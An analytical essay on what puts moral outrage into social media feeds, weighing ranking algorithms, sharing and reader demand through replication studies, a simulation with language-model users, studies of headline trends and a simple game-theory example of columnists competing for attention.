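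In reply, *Estimating the effect size of moral contagion in online networks* (Brady, Rathje and colleagues, 2025) reports a preregistered replication of the original study on 849,266 messages, which found a 15% increase per word. It also combines 27 studies from five laboratories, with an average increase of 12% and a margin of error from 6% to 19%.

This largely establishes that moral-emotional language tends to go with more sharing, though less strongly than the first study found, and not on every topic. It doesn't establish whether the words cause the sharing, because combining correlational studies can't remove a bias they have in common.

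The dispute also provides a rough check on the effect of ranking. All six datasets that Burton and colleagues added concern events after Twitter began ranking its feed. If ranking had greatly increased the reward for moral-emotional language, the relationship should have been stronger in those tweets than in the 2015 ones, but it was mostly weaker. The topics differ too much for this to be strong evidence.

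### How sharing magnifies a small preference

Suppose 100 people see a calm post, and every 100 viewers bring in 80 more by sharing it. The post reaches 100 + 80 + 64 and so on, which adds up to 500 people. If people are 5% more willing to share an angry post, every 100 viewers bring in 84 more, and a post that starts with the same 100 viewers reaches 625 people.

total audience = 100 / (1 − 0.84) = 625

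The angry post reaches 25% more people, although each person is only 5% more likely to share it and no software ranks the posts. Retweet totals include this kind of compounding, so a 12% or 20% difference in retweets could come from a much smaller difference in how likely each person is to share.

Sharing is therefore a third cause of outrage in feeds, alongside ranking and readers' own demand. Like ranking, it can give people posts they wouldn't have chosen, but other users choose the posts. A ranking algorithm that promotes widely shared posts adds to the effect by showing them to people whose friends never shared them.

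### A simulated network

Researchers can build artificial social networks, since they can't rerun Twitter's history without a ranking algorithm. In *Can We Fix Social Media?*, Larooij and Törnberg (2025) built one with 500 users, each played by a language model. They based each user's age, party, religion, interests and other traits on a respondent to an American election survey. At each of 10,000 steps, a random user could write a post about a news story, repost something or follow someone. Each user saw ten posts at a time, five from accounts they followed and five popular ones from accounts they didn't follow.

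The users sorted themselves by party. Larooij and Törnberg measured this with an index that runs from −1, when everyone follows only their own group, to +1, when everyone follows only other groups. It averaged −0.84, so about 92% of follows stayed within a group. Just 10% of posts got 90% of reposts. More partisan users had slightly more followers, but the correlation was only 0.11, and in one of the five runs it was close to zero.

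Larooij and Törnberg then made six changes to the platform, one at a time.

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Show strangers' newest posts instead of their most popular | Attention much more equal, partisan users' advantage larger, no less sorting by party |
| Favour posts with fewer reposts | Attention somewhat more equal |
| Favour posts from political opponents | Little change |
| Favour posts that score high on empathy and reasoning | Partisan users' advantage much smaller, slightly more follows across party lines, attention slightly less equal |
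| Hide follower and repost counts | More following and reposting, otherwise little change |
| Hide biographies | Little change |

Popularity decided half of what each user saw in the basic network, so it doesn't quite support Larooij and Törnberg's claim that these problems arose without recommendation algorithms. The chronological version is a better test, and its users still sorted themselves by party. The researchers attribute this to reposting, which spreads posts and also introduces users to new accounts. If people repost what stirs them up, they end up following accounts that post such material.

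Simulated users may be poor stand-ins for people. A language model told to play a Republican teacher who likes fishing may act more partisan than a real one would, and be less likely to follow people because they share that hobby. Two other language models produced the same general patterns, but they could share this fault because developers train such models on similar text. Some of that text comes from people who were already using ranked feeds, so ranking may have influenced even the simulated network. The simulation also measured who followed and reposted whom, not how outraged the posts were. Larooij and Törnberg call the results a starting point.

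A more modest use of simulated users seems safer. *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (2026) compares several possible platform changes on simulated users before researchers test any of them on people.

### Users who learn what gets likes

People also change what they post. *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks* (Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues, 2021) analyzed 12.7 million tweets by 7,331 users. The study used software to detect anger, disgust or contempt at a moral violation, together with signs such as blame or a wish to punish. This measure is much closer to moral outrage than a count of moral-emotional words.

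When the likes and shares for a user's outraged tweets doubled, the user expressed 2–3% more outrage the next day. Someone who would otherwise have written 40 outraged tweets would write about one more. The effect was smaller for people with a longer history on Twitter, as expected if they had already learned what their followers liked. Likes and shares for tweets that were negative but not outraged had a weaker effect on politically engaged users and no clear effect on the rest.

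A scandal that lasts several days could produce the same pattern, because outraged tweets would get more likes one day and people would have more to be outraged about the next. Brady and colleagues adjusted for events on particular days and got similar results. They also ran two experiments with 240 people on an imitation of Twitter, and rewards again led to more outrage.

Users also copied those around them. In politically extreme networks, where outrage was common, likes had less effect on what people posted. Molly Crockett, one of the researchers, told Yale Alumni Magazine that the greater effect on members of moderate networks suggests how moderate groups can become radicalized. She also blamed the platforms' business model, which the study didn't test. Likes and retweets rewarded outrage on Twitter before 2016 too. But ranking affects how many people see a tweet, and so how many can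 like it, which means it can change how users write even if they don't know how it works.

### Twenty years of headlines

Publishers get feedback on a much larger scale. Headlines have become longer and more negative over the past two decades, according to a study of about 40 million English-language headlines led by Pietro Nickl and described in the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Journalism*. Noun phrases such as "Earthquake in Myanmar" gave way to full sentences. Pronouns and question words became more common, and on most measures headlines grew more like Upworthy's. Both quality papers and tabloids became more negative in tone.

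Nickl calls this cultural selection. A style that gets more clicks gets used more often, whether or not editors intend the change. That seems likely for question words, which withhold information that the reader has to click to get. Length has a simpler explanation, since headlines on a web page don't have to fit a narrow column. The institute adds that social media algorithms reinforce the trend, but doesn't describe any test of this.

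### Clicks, shares or ranking

Publishers could have been responding to clicks on their own sites, to sharing, or to what ranked feeds promoted. Anger and fear, which Rozado and colleagues found rising in headlines, helped sharing at the *Times* more than clicks at Upworthy, so the trend looks more like a response to sharing than to clicks. It could equally be a response to ranked feeds that reward shares, and the news itself may have become more alarming. I would treat this only as a reason to look harder at sharing.

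Comparing the same outlet's headlines and tweets gives more direct evidence. *How-to Present News on Social Media* (2020) found that most outlets used catchier language on Twitter than on their own sites. About a quarter of articles with plain headlines had clickbait tweets. Outlets were evidently writing for social media, but the comparison doesn't show whether they were trying to appeal to people who retweet or to the ranking algorithm. Researchers could learn more by comparing headlines and tweets from before and after 2016. If the gap was just as wide before then, when Twitter's feed was chronological, ranking probably didn't create it.

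Facebook's treatment of news since 2021 offers another possible test. *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025) examined 5.2 million posts by 40 American news organisations. It concludes that Facebook's changes greatly reduced the visibility of news, judging by users' reactions, while the supply of news posts held up. Reactions to sports, entertainment and retail pages didn't fall in the same way. Facebook ended the policy in January 2025. If outlets had been writing angry headlines to suit Facebook's ranking algorithm, headlines at the outlets that relied on Facebook most should have become less angry after 2021, compared with those at the outlets that relied on it least, and angrier again in 2025. Newsroom records would also help, particularly any that show whether editors chose headlines by clicks or by shares.

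A platform can't easily settle the question with its usual tests. *Modeling Content Creator Incentives on Algorithm-Curated Platforms* (2022) notes that platforms can't easily assign producers to separate versions of a ranker, and that producers often take time to adapt. A two-week test would end before most of them had changed anything.

### Why demand and the algorithm have no separate shares

That paper models producers as players in a game who compete for limited attention. A simple version with invented numbers shows why nobody can divide the blame neatly.

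Suppose two columnists compete for 100 views. If they write in the same tone, they get 50 each. Readers slightly prefer anger, so in a chronological feed, a columnist who turns angry while the other stays calm gets 55. A ranked feed magnifies that preference, and the angry columnist gets 70. Writing angrily also has a downside, such as lost friends or a worse reputation, which each columnist considers as bad as losing 10 views.

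In the chronological feed, a columnist who turns angry gets 55 − 10 = 45, less than the 50 from staying calm, so both stay calm. In the ranked feed, the first to turn angry gets 70 − 10 = 60, so one columnist does. The other is left with 30 views and turns angry too, because that brings 50 − 10 = 40. Both end up with 40, less than the 50 they started with.

Removing the ranker eliminates the anger. So does keeping the ranker but removing readers' slight preference for anger, because anger then gets no extra views. Each cause seems to account for 100% of the anger, so the two shares can't add up to a sensible total. The same would be true of sharing if the preference lay in what people passed on.

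Suppose a researcher audits this platform after both columnists have adapted. The ranked and chronological feeds both contain only angry columns, because neither columnist writes anything else. The researcher would conclude that ranking adds no anger, even though both columnists would have stayed calm without it.

Real writers adapt only partly, and audits do find a gap between ranked and chronological feeds. But past ranking has probably affected the chronological feed too. Some people write as they do because outrage once brought them likes, and the political parties that told Facebook they had changed their posts after 2018 may have kept the new style. Efstratiou and colleagues warn that giving agitating accounts extra exposure creates perverse incentives, especially because the platform later let users earn money from posts. People also keep following accounts that a ranking algorithm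 introduced them to, as Gauthier and colleagues found on X.

Ranking may also have made people less careful about whom they follow. In a purely chronological feed, a user who tires of an angry acquaintance has to unfollow him to stop seeing his posts. If a ranking algorithm pushes his posts far down her feed, she may never bother, and they will reappear as soon as a researcher switches her to chronological order. Her chronological feed would then be angrier than the one she would have had if ranking had never existed.

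The bias could also go in the opposite direction. A ranker that demotes low-quality pages gives their owners less reason to keep producing content, so the chronological feed on such a platform may be better than it would have been without ranking. On platforms where ranking rewards anger, audits and experiments probably understate how much outrage it has added, but by how much is unknown.

The users Twitter kept on a chronological feed after 2016 avoided part of this problem. *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (2021) puts the group at nearly 2 million daily active accounts. They chose whom to follow without the influence of a ranked home feed, but they still read posts written for other users' ranked feeds.
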